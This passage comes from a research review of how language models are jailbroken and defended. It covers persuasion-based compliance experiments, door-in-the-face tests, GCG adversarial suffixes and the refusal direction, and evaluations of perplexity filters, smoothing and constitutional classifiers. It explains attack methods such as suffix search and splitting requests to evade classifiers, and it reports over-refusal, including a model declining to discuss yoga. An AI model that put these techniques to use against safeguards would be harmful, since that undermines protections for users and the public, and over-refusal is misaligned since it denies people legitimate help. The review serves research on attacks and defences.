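| Reciprocity | A bigger favour to the model | 12% to 23% | 85% to 92% | 24% to 31% |
| Scarcity | Little time left | 13% to 85% | 48% to 77% | 54% to 63% |
| Social proof | Many others doing the same | 90% to 96% | 1% to 18% | 57% to 76% |
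| Unity | A shared bond, such as family | 2% to 47% | 30% to 54% | 23% to 45% |

All seven control prompts in the drug column contained the same request, and none was meant to persuade, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Incidental changes of wording could therefore matter more than any principle of persuasion, as one would expect if safety training had covered some phrasings and missed others. For the same reason, the table cannot be used to rank the principles, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. A different way of invoking authority might have produced a very different result.

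The controls were not always neutral. Naming someone ignorant of AI might have made the model more cautious than naming nobody, which would exaggerate the effect of naming an expert.

In 70,000 further conversations, with three other insults and two other drugs, the average increase was 28 points instead of 39. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of the cases. In the rest, the model already complied or refused so consistently that adding persuasion made no difference.

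### 126,000 conversations with newer models

In the larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three models that reason in writing before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model how to make six regulated substances, with a persuasive message and a control for each persuasion principle, and ran every combination 500 times.

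Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. These figures include partial answers, which named chemicals but left out details such as quantities or temperatures, so they overstate how often users got complete instructions. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, but their size varied considerably. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, presenting a question as coming from the user's sister instead of a stranger raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one substance.

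Commitment had the largest effect, at 36 points, and without it the average increase would have been about 12 points instead of 16. It is also the hardest result to interpret, because in the persuasive version the model had already answered a similar question earlier in the conversation. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so the model may have treated its earlier answer as an example to follow. The resulting behavior could look just like a person's effort to be consistent but have a different cause.

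The 16-point increase also depends on which substances the researchers chose. After a pilot, they kept substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.9, from 0.353/0.647 = 0.55 to 0.513/0.487 = 1.05. The same multiplier would raise a 1% compliance rate to only 1.9%. That increase could still matter to someone who can keep trying, because over 100 independent attempts it would raise the chance of at least one success from 63% to 85%.

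Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning that they behave as if they had human motives. They don't claim that models feel flattered or obliged. They say they don't know exactly why persuasion works, but they consider inheritance from human text the most plausible explanation. The results support the claim about behaviour but are weaker evidence about its cause, because all seven principles were known to work on people. To test the cause, the researchers would also need equally noticeable cues that don't persuade people.

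Two of them, Meincke and Shapiro, described to a journalist an observation that comes close to such a test. In Dolan (2026), *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, they say that models are more likely to do something if told that a survey of people favoured it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. Both messages are unusual, so a gap in safety training doesn't easily explain the difference. Training on human writing could explain it, because that writing is full of people following other people and rarely includes surveys of AIs. They gave no figures, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

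They also told Dolan that newer models comply much less when they detect a tactic, as people do when they notice someone trying to manipulate them. A model could have learned this from human writing too, or its developers could have trained it to recognise such tactics.

Models also differ in which cues affect them. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) tested Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion on six open models and found that each model had its own pattern of susceptibility, which the paper compares to personality differences. Developers train on much of the same public writing, so weaknesses inherited from it would not be enough to explain these differences without some contribution from other parts of training.

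### Asking for too much first

The door-in-the-face technique provides a better test because models don't all respond to it in the same direction. Someone makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for the smaller thing they actually wanted. In the original 1975 field experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. Later reviews found a reliable but much weaker effect.

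*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine models in August 2026 by making a large request before a smaller one. Each of the 60 smaller requests asked for the model's opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserved a particular criticism. The larger version asked the model to rank all institutions of that kind, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. In another condition, the model answered a harmless factual question on the same topic before receiving the smaller request.

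| Model | Complied when asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
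| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The technique worked on four Claude models and backfired on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. The 36.5-point gain on Claude Opus 5 was slightly larger than the effect measured in humans in 1975.

Another condition, in which the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic, helps explain the split. All nine models complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after this unrelated refusal, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Backing down to a smaller request therefore seems to help with every model, as it does with people. The effect of having just refused something differs between models. An unrelated refusal made Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 comply more often with the next request, but made five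 other models comply significantly less often. On Opus 5, this effect accounts for 16.8 of the 36.5 points.

Jordan suggests that a model tends to stick to the policy implied by its previous reply. A model that has refused to declare an objective ranking can still offer a hedged opinion without contradicting itself, but if it has refused to write harmful instructions, the same refusal covers a shorter version.

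These results count against the simplest form of the inheritance argument. If human writing determined how models respond, the technique should not help one model and hurt another. The results are still consistent with a weaker form, in which models learn to respond to a concession but other parts of their training can outweigh that tendency. They also count against the simplest form of the rival explanation, because adding a harmless question to the conversation made all nine models refuse more often rather than less.

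The experiment tested only one kind of request, in English, and most of the models' refusals concerned whether anyone could fairly make such a judgement, not whether the answer would be dangerous. On requests that six of the models had sometimes refused in public tests, the technique did not significantly increase compliance, and Claude Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often than when asked directly.

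Changing what the user asked for had a far greater effect. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, and had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The model then complied in all four attempts for 263 of them. If the rewriting had made no difference, this would have happened for about 29. A persuasive message may therefore succeed because it asks for something milder, even if the persuasion has no effect.

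### Persuasion in five languages

That problem affects *IndicSafeEval* (2026), in which Mondal, Mamta and colleagues tested persuasion in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Punjabi and English. They had a language model rewrite 300 harmful questions in English using six techniques, including appeals to authority and logic, then translated the results into the other four languages. In the Indian languages, the persuasive versions raised the rate of harmful answers over the plain questions by 39.1 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 31.6 for Gemma3-4B and 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. But some of the published rewrites change the question from how to commit a crime to how it usually happens, so part of the increase may come from the different request rather than from persuasion.

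Comparing languages could in principle help separate the explanations. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so gaps in that training should make models easier to jailbreak in other languages. If models learn susceptibility from text, they should be easier to persuade in languages that make up more of their training data.

Averaged over five models, persuasive requests succeeded 72.3% of the time in Hindi, 66.5% in Marathi, 66.4% in Bengali, 66.2% in English and 58.6% in Punjabi. English should have had the lowest rate if safety training mattered most and the highest if exposure to text did, so the results don't fit either prediction neatly.

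Persuasion raised the rate of harmful answers least for Llama-3.1-8B, because the model often answered harmful questions in the Indian languages even without persuasion, which points to a gap in safety training. Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, gave harmful answers to 68.3% of persuasive requests in Hindi but only 26.1% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi.

Mondal and colleagues think that such low rates often reflect poor fluency, since a short or garbled answer is unlikely to count as harmful. In one test with Punjabi requests about illegal activity, telling the model to answer in English raised the success rate from 68.9% to 82.2%. But poor fluency doesn't fully explain the low rates, because the Nanda model explicitly refused 59.5% of the Bengali requests and only 15.0% of the Hindi ones.

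The translated prompts also carry over English ways of persuading. A better test of whether models inherit human weaknesses would use appeals that are common in Punjabi writing but rare in English, and check whether they work better on models trained on more Punjabi text.

### A remedy for people that backfires on models

If models shared human weaknesses closely, a remedy that helps people might be expected to help models too. Aydin looked at this with CCS-7, a set of seven weaknesses that each have a human parallel. One is adopting a false identity on request, and another is letting emotional wording change a recommendation. The tests covered seven models and 12,180 trials. For each weakness, Aydin put the principles of the three-minute lesson for people into a short instruction and measured

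η = 1 − (error rate with the instruction / error rate without it).

A positive η means that the instruction helped, and a negative one means that it made things worse.

The effect of instructions depended heavily on the weakness. Telling a model to state its true role cut false identities by at least 90% in all seven models. When a long conversation gradually pushed models towards one view, instructions did little for most of them. When the weakness was emotional wording, instructions cut errors by 96% in Kimi K2 but raised them by 70% in a Mistral model.

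The instruction to verify claims had the worst result, making six of the seven models repeat a falsehood from the prompt more often. In the Mistral model the rate rose from 30.3% to 71.2%, an increase of 135% (η = 1 − 71.2/30.3 = −1.35). Elsewhere the same paper gives the rates as 40% and 88%, which would be an increase of 120%. Aydin suggests that the models could not verify claims without an outside source to check, and instead gave more weight to what was in the prompt.

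This is a reason to test a defence borrowed from people before relying on it in models. It is weaker evidence that models and people fail for different reasons, because people answered questions about situations at work while the models wrote about technical claims. Aydin also tried only one wording of each instruction. The measure counted the false claims a model echoed, so a model that repeated a claim to correct it would have looked more gullible unless the scoring allowed for this.

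### Whether deliberation protects people

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that semantic jailbreaks work because models lack the ability to reason about conflicting norms. People are open to the same tricks, he says, but have this ability as a safeguard.

Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. A user who pretends to be a struggling student makes a refusal seem unkind, and a fictional setting can make the danger seem irrelevant. Millière thinks many of the most effective jailbreaks work by creating such a conflict or hiding it.

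People often face such conflicts between duties. Millière uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a duty that counts in favour of an action and what someone ought to do after weighing everything. A person who has promised to meet a friend has a reason to go, but should stop on the way to prevent a serious accident. People often react on instinct, and fraudsters exploit this by adding time pressure or stress. But when the stakes are high and people have time, they can compare the two duties and overrule their first reaction.

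Millière argues that preference training gives a model nothing like this. It strengthens tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of prompt, and when two tendencies conflict, the wording of the prompt determines which one prevails. Models can usually identify a far-fetched story as implausible when asked directly, so he rejects the idea that such stories work because models have too little knowledge of the world. Adding more examples to safety training would block known tricks but leave the model open to new ones.

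Millière's claim that people resist better than models is plausible, but he supports it with research on moral reasoning and fraud, not with an experiment that put both through the same attack. In some classic studies, people complied readily. In a 1966 study that Meincke and colleagues cite, a caller claiming to be a doctor told nurses to give a drug in breach of the rules, and 21 of the 22 set out to do it. Meincke and colleagues also note that the effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times as large as those usual in social science. That fits Millière's view, but such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of requests and wording.

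His evidence about reasoning models is now old. He attacked DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, and found that it sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its written reasoning but complied anyway. At other times it revealed the harmful information in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer. OpenAI's o1 did better but failed to block 28% of the most effective attacks in a standard test.

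The newer results support part of his argument. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash all reasoned before answering, and persuasion still raised their compliance. The increase was less than half as large as in GPT-4o mini, but reasoning may not be the cause, because the two studies used different requests, messages and scoring. Nobody tested the same three models with reasoning turned off. All three are also among their makers' smaller models, and larger ones may resist persuasion better.

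Other findings fit Millière's argument less well. He wrote that models have no mechanism for detecting and resolving these conflicts, but newer models sometimes identified flattery in their reasoning, and Meincke and Shapiro report that compliance drops sharply when this happens. That is a form of detection, though not yet the weighing Millière has in mind. A user who flatters a model may have a reasonable request, and a model that refuses because of the flattery is still letting an irrelevant cue decide its response.

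Models can also resist a tactic without showing any sign that they noticed it. None of the 5,400 replies in Jordan's door-in-the-face condition mentioned a persuasion technique, not even those from the models on which the tactic backfired.

Millière sees promise in OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, which trains a model to recall written safety rules while reasoning, then rewards it for applying them well. In o1, this reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, although the model could still be jailbroken. He accepts that people sometimes fail despite being able to deliberate, but blames pressures such as haste and overload, which need not affect a machine. He therefore thinks developers should aim for models that resist manipulation better than people do.

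## Jailbreaks found by automated search

In a search-based jailbreak, an algorithm tries many pieces of added text and keeps those that make a model more likely to comply. The result is often a string of word fragments and punctuation that means nothing to a reader, yet a model that refuses a harmful request may grant it when the string is added to the end. The string needs no false authority, story or flattery to work. No such string is known to make people break rules, so these jailbreaks point to a weakness in how models process text rather than one learned from human behaviour.

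### What the search looks for

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the ones that follow. A reply that opens by agreeing to help usually goes on to help, so the search can concentrate on the opening. It looks for added text s that makes this loss as small as possible:

L(s) = −log P(compliant opening | request followed by s).

The loss is 9.2 if the model would open with the compliant words once in 10,000 tries, and 0.69 if it would do so half the time. The loss depends only on this probability, so the search will accept any text that raises it, even if the text is meaningless.

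Attackers who have the model's weights can use gradients to estimate how each possible change to the text would affect the loss, and then test only the promising changes. Attackers without the weights have to send inputs, look at the replies and keep the changes that seem to help. That usually takes many more queries, which gives the developer a chance to notice the attack.

### The claim that suffixes transfer between models

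*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search for suffixes, or strings added to the end of a request. Earlier automatic methods had struggled against safety-trained chat models. GCG found suffixes that drew harmful answers from the open model Vicuna for 99 of 100 requests.

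More alarmingly, the researchers claimed that the suffixes transferred to other models. They searched for a single suffix that worked on many requests and several open models at once, then tried it on commercial models whose weights they did not have. They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. If such transfer were reliable, an attacker could prepare a jailbreak on an open model and use it on almost any other. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were the most vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

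Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested 13 open models and found that GCG suffixes transferred between them inconsistently. Transfer was especially poor to models whose safety training had used RLHF or DPO, and on three of these the suffixes produced no increase in harmful answers. Suffixes made for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not work on the 13-billion-parameter version. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They dispute that GCG reliably finds transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes exist.

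In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen 2.5 suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Suffixes therefore transfer inconsistently, but that is still useful to an attacker who can make many and needs only one to work.

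### What a suffix does inside the model

Chatbot software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message to mark where the message ends and the reply begins. At these positions, the model uses attention to gather information for the start of its answer. Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones and gives some tokens more weight than others.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced how suffixes affect these positions, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They made 1,200 suffixes with GCG, each for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. The researchers call a suffix more universal if it works on more requests.

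When the researchers blocked the flow of attention from the suffix to the final markers in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of them failed. In a reverse test, they copied the attention output at the markers from a successful jailbreak into a failed one with the same request, and most of the failed ones then succeeded. The suffix does more than produce a compliant opening, since blocking the flow still stopped over 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes when the researchers supplied that opening themselves.

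To measure a suffix's influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated its share of the attention output at the last marker. If Y is the total output and Y_s is the part that comes from the suffix, then

dominance = (Y_s · Y) / (Y · Y),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose the total is (4, 0), of which the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request (1, −1). The suffix's dominance is 12/16 = 0.75 and the request's is 4/16 = 0.25. The shares of all the tokens add up to 1.

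GCG suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant as other added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the harmful request lost most of its influence. More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant, with a moderate correlation of 0.55 in the layer measured most closely. The pattern held even among attempts the model refused, so it isn't simply a by-product of success.

If the suffix's dominance causes the jailbreak, reducing that dominance should help prevent it. A defender doesn't know which part of a message is the suffix, so the researchers took the strongest 1% of attention links from anywhere in the user's text to the final markers and cut each to a tenth of its strength.

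| Model | Jailbreak success before | Jailbreak success after | Change on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points |

The defence has little downside, but the researchers tested it only on suffixes that weren't designed to evade it. A search run against a defended model might find suffixes that rely on many weaker links instead. The tested models are also small, and nobody has shown that the defence works on a leading commercial model.

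### The refusal direction

Information that reaches the final markers affects whether the model refuses. At each position, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these lists for harmful and harmless requests:

r = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests.

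In a toy model with only two numbers, the average might be (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so r = (2, 0). Erasing this direction means setting the first number to zero, and adding r to a harmless request moves it to where harmful ones usually lie.

Real models have thousands of such numbers, but the same approach worked in all 13 open chat models the researchers tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

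Arditi and colleagues also tested a suffix on a small Qwen model, using 128 harmful requests. The suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. With the suffix added, the attention heads that contributed most to refusal attended less to the request and more to the suffix. This result comes from one suffix on one model, but it fits the broader pattern that Ben-Tov and colleagues found later.

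The refusal direction also helps explain why some suffixes transfer to new requests. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix pushed activations away from this direction, and found that suffixes with a stronger push worked on more requests. Requests that activated the direction only weakly without a suffix were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original mattered much less, explaining under 5% of the variation in whether the suffix worked.

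### What later work has revised

Later studies agree that the direction matters but dispute that there is only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to search for directions that control refusal, instead of comparing averages. It found several that work independently, and regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

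*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models may decline, including dangerous, incomplete and impossible ones. Each set had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details. With the direction for dangerous requests erased, the model still declined about 30 to 50% of the incomplete or impossible ones.

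Wrongful refusals may work differently from refusals of harmful requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), erasing a single direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But at the same layer, the harmless requests that the model wrongly refused had internal representations similar to those of requests it answered. Weakening the main refusal direction may therefore be a poor way to reduce wrongful refusals.

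Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the refusal direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a signal for harmfulness at the end of the user's message and a signal for refusal at the end of the formatting markers. When they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, pushing activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong.

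*HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five model families and proposed training that ties the two signals together. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extended the finding to models that reason before answering. In one of these, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the two directions had a similarity of only 0.16. The evidence that the harmfulness direction affects a model's judgement is weaker. Pushing along this direction reversed 33% of replies in one Qwen model, but a similar result in a Llama model disappeared in a more carefully controlled test.

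If a model still internally represents a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing, a separate detector could read that representation. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier.

### Why nonsense is easy to catch, and fluent text is not

A simpler detector needs no access to the model's activations, because nonsense suffixes look nothing like ordinary writing. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

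exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)).

Perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 20,000 if it gives each one a probability of 1 in 20,000. A string of unrelated fragments is less predictable than ordinary prose, so a filter can block inputs whose perplexity is above some limit.

The filter has to examine short stretches of text. Suppose a request has 50 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 20,000. The perplexity of the whole message is only about 144, because the ordinary tokens bring down the average. A strict limit also blocks honest users who paste in serial numbers, unusual code or text in a language the model knows poorly.

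Nonsense suffixes are also fragile, because changing one character can change how the text splits into tokens and so break the exact sequence the search found. Robey and colleagues, cited by Meade and colleagues, found that many attacks are sensitive to such small edits and based a defence on this. Their system makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and follows the majority.

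For example, if a suffix still works in 20% of the edited copies, it works in a majority of five copies only 6% of the time. But a fluent jailbreak keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors. If it works in 90% of copies, it wins the vote 99% of the time, so the vote makes it slightly more reliable. The defence also multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

Attackers can search only among fluent texts, for instance by having another language model write the candidates. This narrows the search, but the resulting jailbreak has ordinary perplexity and still works after small edits. It may also work partly through its meaning, like a semantic jailbreak. A defender then has to judge the content of the exchange instead of how strange the text looks.

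### Classifiers that check the conversation

Developers now use trained classifiers to defend against these jailbreaks. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. Because the output classifier checks the model's answer, it can stop harmful text even when a suffix found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) search has got past the model's own refusal.

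According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers could still get past it by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or having the model answer in code words. These methods often made the model less capable. In one test, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32%.

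*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer designs against an updated version of the old one. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

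| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last design is a simple formula that estimates harmfulness from activations Claude already produces, so running it takes almost no extra compute. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, which then classified the exchange together with the probe. The combination works well partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

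The reduction in computation is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the old design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious attacks on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different models, and the rewards and questions changed between tests. For the last design, no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Paid testers also found none for the two-stage design before it, but experts outside that programme later did, using considerable effort and automated tools.

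### The cost in refused requests

Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% as the rate at which it refuses harmless queries, down 87% from 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues define the figure more broadly, as the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month of background testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower. The 0.05% is about a third lower than the old design's 0.073% in the table.

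An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most often. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, the system would refuse 5% of those queries. A researcher who works with dangerous pathogens could be refused every day, even if most users never were.

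### How safeguards compare across developers

Independent tests show that some companies' models are much harder to jailbreak than others. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that its attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it found no universal jailbreak that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. The estimated cost was more than 100 times as high for the most secure model as for the least secure.

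A system that withstands one set of tests may still be insecure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Still, defences can make attacks much harder. For some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as they did to jailbreak another released six months earlier.

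Protection is also uneven within a single model, because developers concentrate on the most dangerous subjects. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to develop, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much safer. Capability test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, which suggests security depends mainly on how much work developers put into it.

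Classifiers also protect only the conversations they cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's risk report, says roughly 50,000 people had access to Claude without this protection. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the exchanges the classifiers flagged never reached a reviewer.

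## Combining the analysis of meaning with the analysis of algorithms

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request, then grants it when the user adds that a famous chemist has approved it. Someone who analyses the meaning can identify the appeal as a false claim of authority and suggest other wordings that might work the same way. But the text alone doesn't show whether the model responded to the authority, to the mention of chemistry or simply to a longer message. Someone who analyses the algorithm can measure how far the addition weakened the model's refusal signal. A nonsense suffix can weaken that signal too, so the measurement doesn't explain why a chemist's approval has any effect.

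The answer matters for defence. If the model defers to experts, training it to question credentials should help against invented professors as well as invented chemists. That training would be wasted if any addition of the same length would have worked.

### Attacks on circuitry and attacks on gaps in training

In *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Jacob Pfau sorts attacks by what they exploit rather than by how they read. A cognition attack exploits a model's particular circuitry. Any capable model has generally useful internal structures, and some unusual inputs combine them in ways that cause failures. A generalisation attack exploits behaviour that training left unspecified. For example, people's ratings of answers to ordinary questions don't determine what a model should do when a user says someone will kill them unless they get bomb-making instructions.

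Fluent text can exploit a model's circuitry as well as gaps in its training. For example, Meincke and colleagues found that models complied much more often when a milder request came first. The models' tendency to continue patterns may explain this. That tendency is normally useful because it lets a model learn from examples in a prompt.

Text that looks like nonsense is just as hard to classify. Pfau counts both GCG suffixes and requests in base-64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, as cognition attacks. Under Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, an encoded request would instead exploit a gap in training. One test would be to add some encoded requests to the safety training. If the model then also refused requests in other codes, a gap in training would be the better description.

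The table combines Pfau's distinction with how the attacker found the attack, and adds human examples.

| | Exploits particular circuitry | Exploits a gap in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Found by insight** | Model: a conversation that sets up a pattern of compliance. Person: an optical illusion | Model: the story about the bomb. Person: a con artist's story |
| **Found by search** | Model: a GCG suffix. Person: an order of symbols that an algorithm picked to cause mistakes | Model: a fluent jailbreak that another model refined by trial and error. Person: a message chosen by A/B testing |

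For a person, "training" means upbringing, education and experience. Explaining the trick to the person often shows which column a human case belongs in. Someone who knows from measuring that two lines are equal may still see one as longer, but someone who has heard how a particular fraud works is much less likely to fall for it.

The message chosen by A/B testing is the least certain entry. The test records which version more people clicked but not why, so someone still has to explain the result. The winning message might make a false promise that readers haven't learned to distrust, or its layout might just catch the eye.

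Pfau expects the two kinds of attack to need different remedies. More varied training data should steadily close gaps in training, but its effect on circuitry attacks is less clear. Rewording or filtering the input should stop many circuitry attacks, because they depend on exact details, but it should do little against a story that exploits a gap in training.

### Defences tested on the other kind of attack

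*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) offers some evidence on that last prediction. This audit tested six defences on fluent jailbreaks, although most of the defences were developed against machine-made text such as suffixes. The tests used six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. For each defence, the audit stated what the defence assumed about attacks and predicted how it would fail if the assumption was wrong.

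Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average.

| Defence | What it assumes | Result on fluent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Change random characters in several copies and take a vote | Small edits break the attack | 15.2% succeeded |
| Delete text from the end and check the rest | The attack sits at the end | 13.2% succeeded, however much text it deleted |
| Hide some words and have the model fill them in | Filling in the gaps removes the attack | 10.7% succeeded |
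| Reword several copies and take a vote | Rewording breaks the attack | 16.0% succeeded |
| Block improbable text | Attacks look improbable | It detected none |
| Watch a conversation for growing signs of harm | Harmful conversations look steadily worse | It missed 88% of successful attacks |

The attack's meaning explains the failures. The intent of a role-play prompt is spread over the whole text, so deleting the last half still leaves a role-play prompt. Rewording preserves the meaning, which is what makes the attack work. When a model fills in the hidden words of a story, the most natural result is the same story.

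Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe, but their evidence is weak. Their main example is Phi-4, which complied with 24% of attacks without a defence and 38% when the defence changed random characters (p ≈ 0.03). This was one of 30 such comparisons, of which one or two would probably reach that level by chance. The figures also vary for reasons unrelated to the defences. Gemma 4's compliance rate rose from 0% to 5% with the filter for improbable text switched on, although that filter only blocks text and so cannot make a model more compliant.

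The conversation monitor had a different test, in which the attacker spread each request over four turns. Its developers had designed it for such attacks, and it had done well on their own benchmark. But they had not specified exactly how it should add up evidence across turns, so Pratap and colleagues supplied a rule, which may explain part of the failure.

A model's own training mattered more than most of the defences. Four of the six models refused all 100 single-message attacks with no defence added. But one of those four, DeepSeek-R1, complied in 75.7% of the conversations that spread a request over several turns. Its training seems to have taught it to refuse single-message attacks but not multi-turn ones.

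The results fit Pfau's prediction but don't test it directly, because the audit selected attacks for fluency rather than for what they exploit. The results also cover only defences that work on the input. Classifiers that judge the meaning of a whole exchange, like those Anthropic uses, might do much better.

### Named concepts and meaningless suffixes

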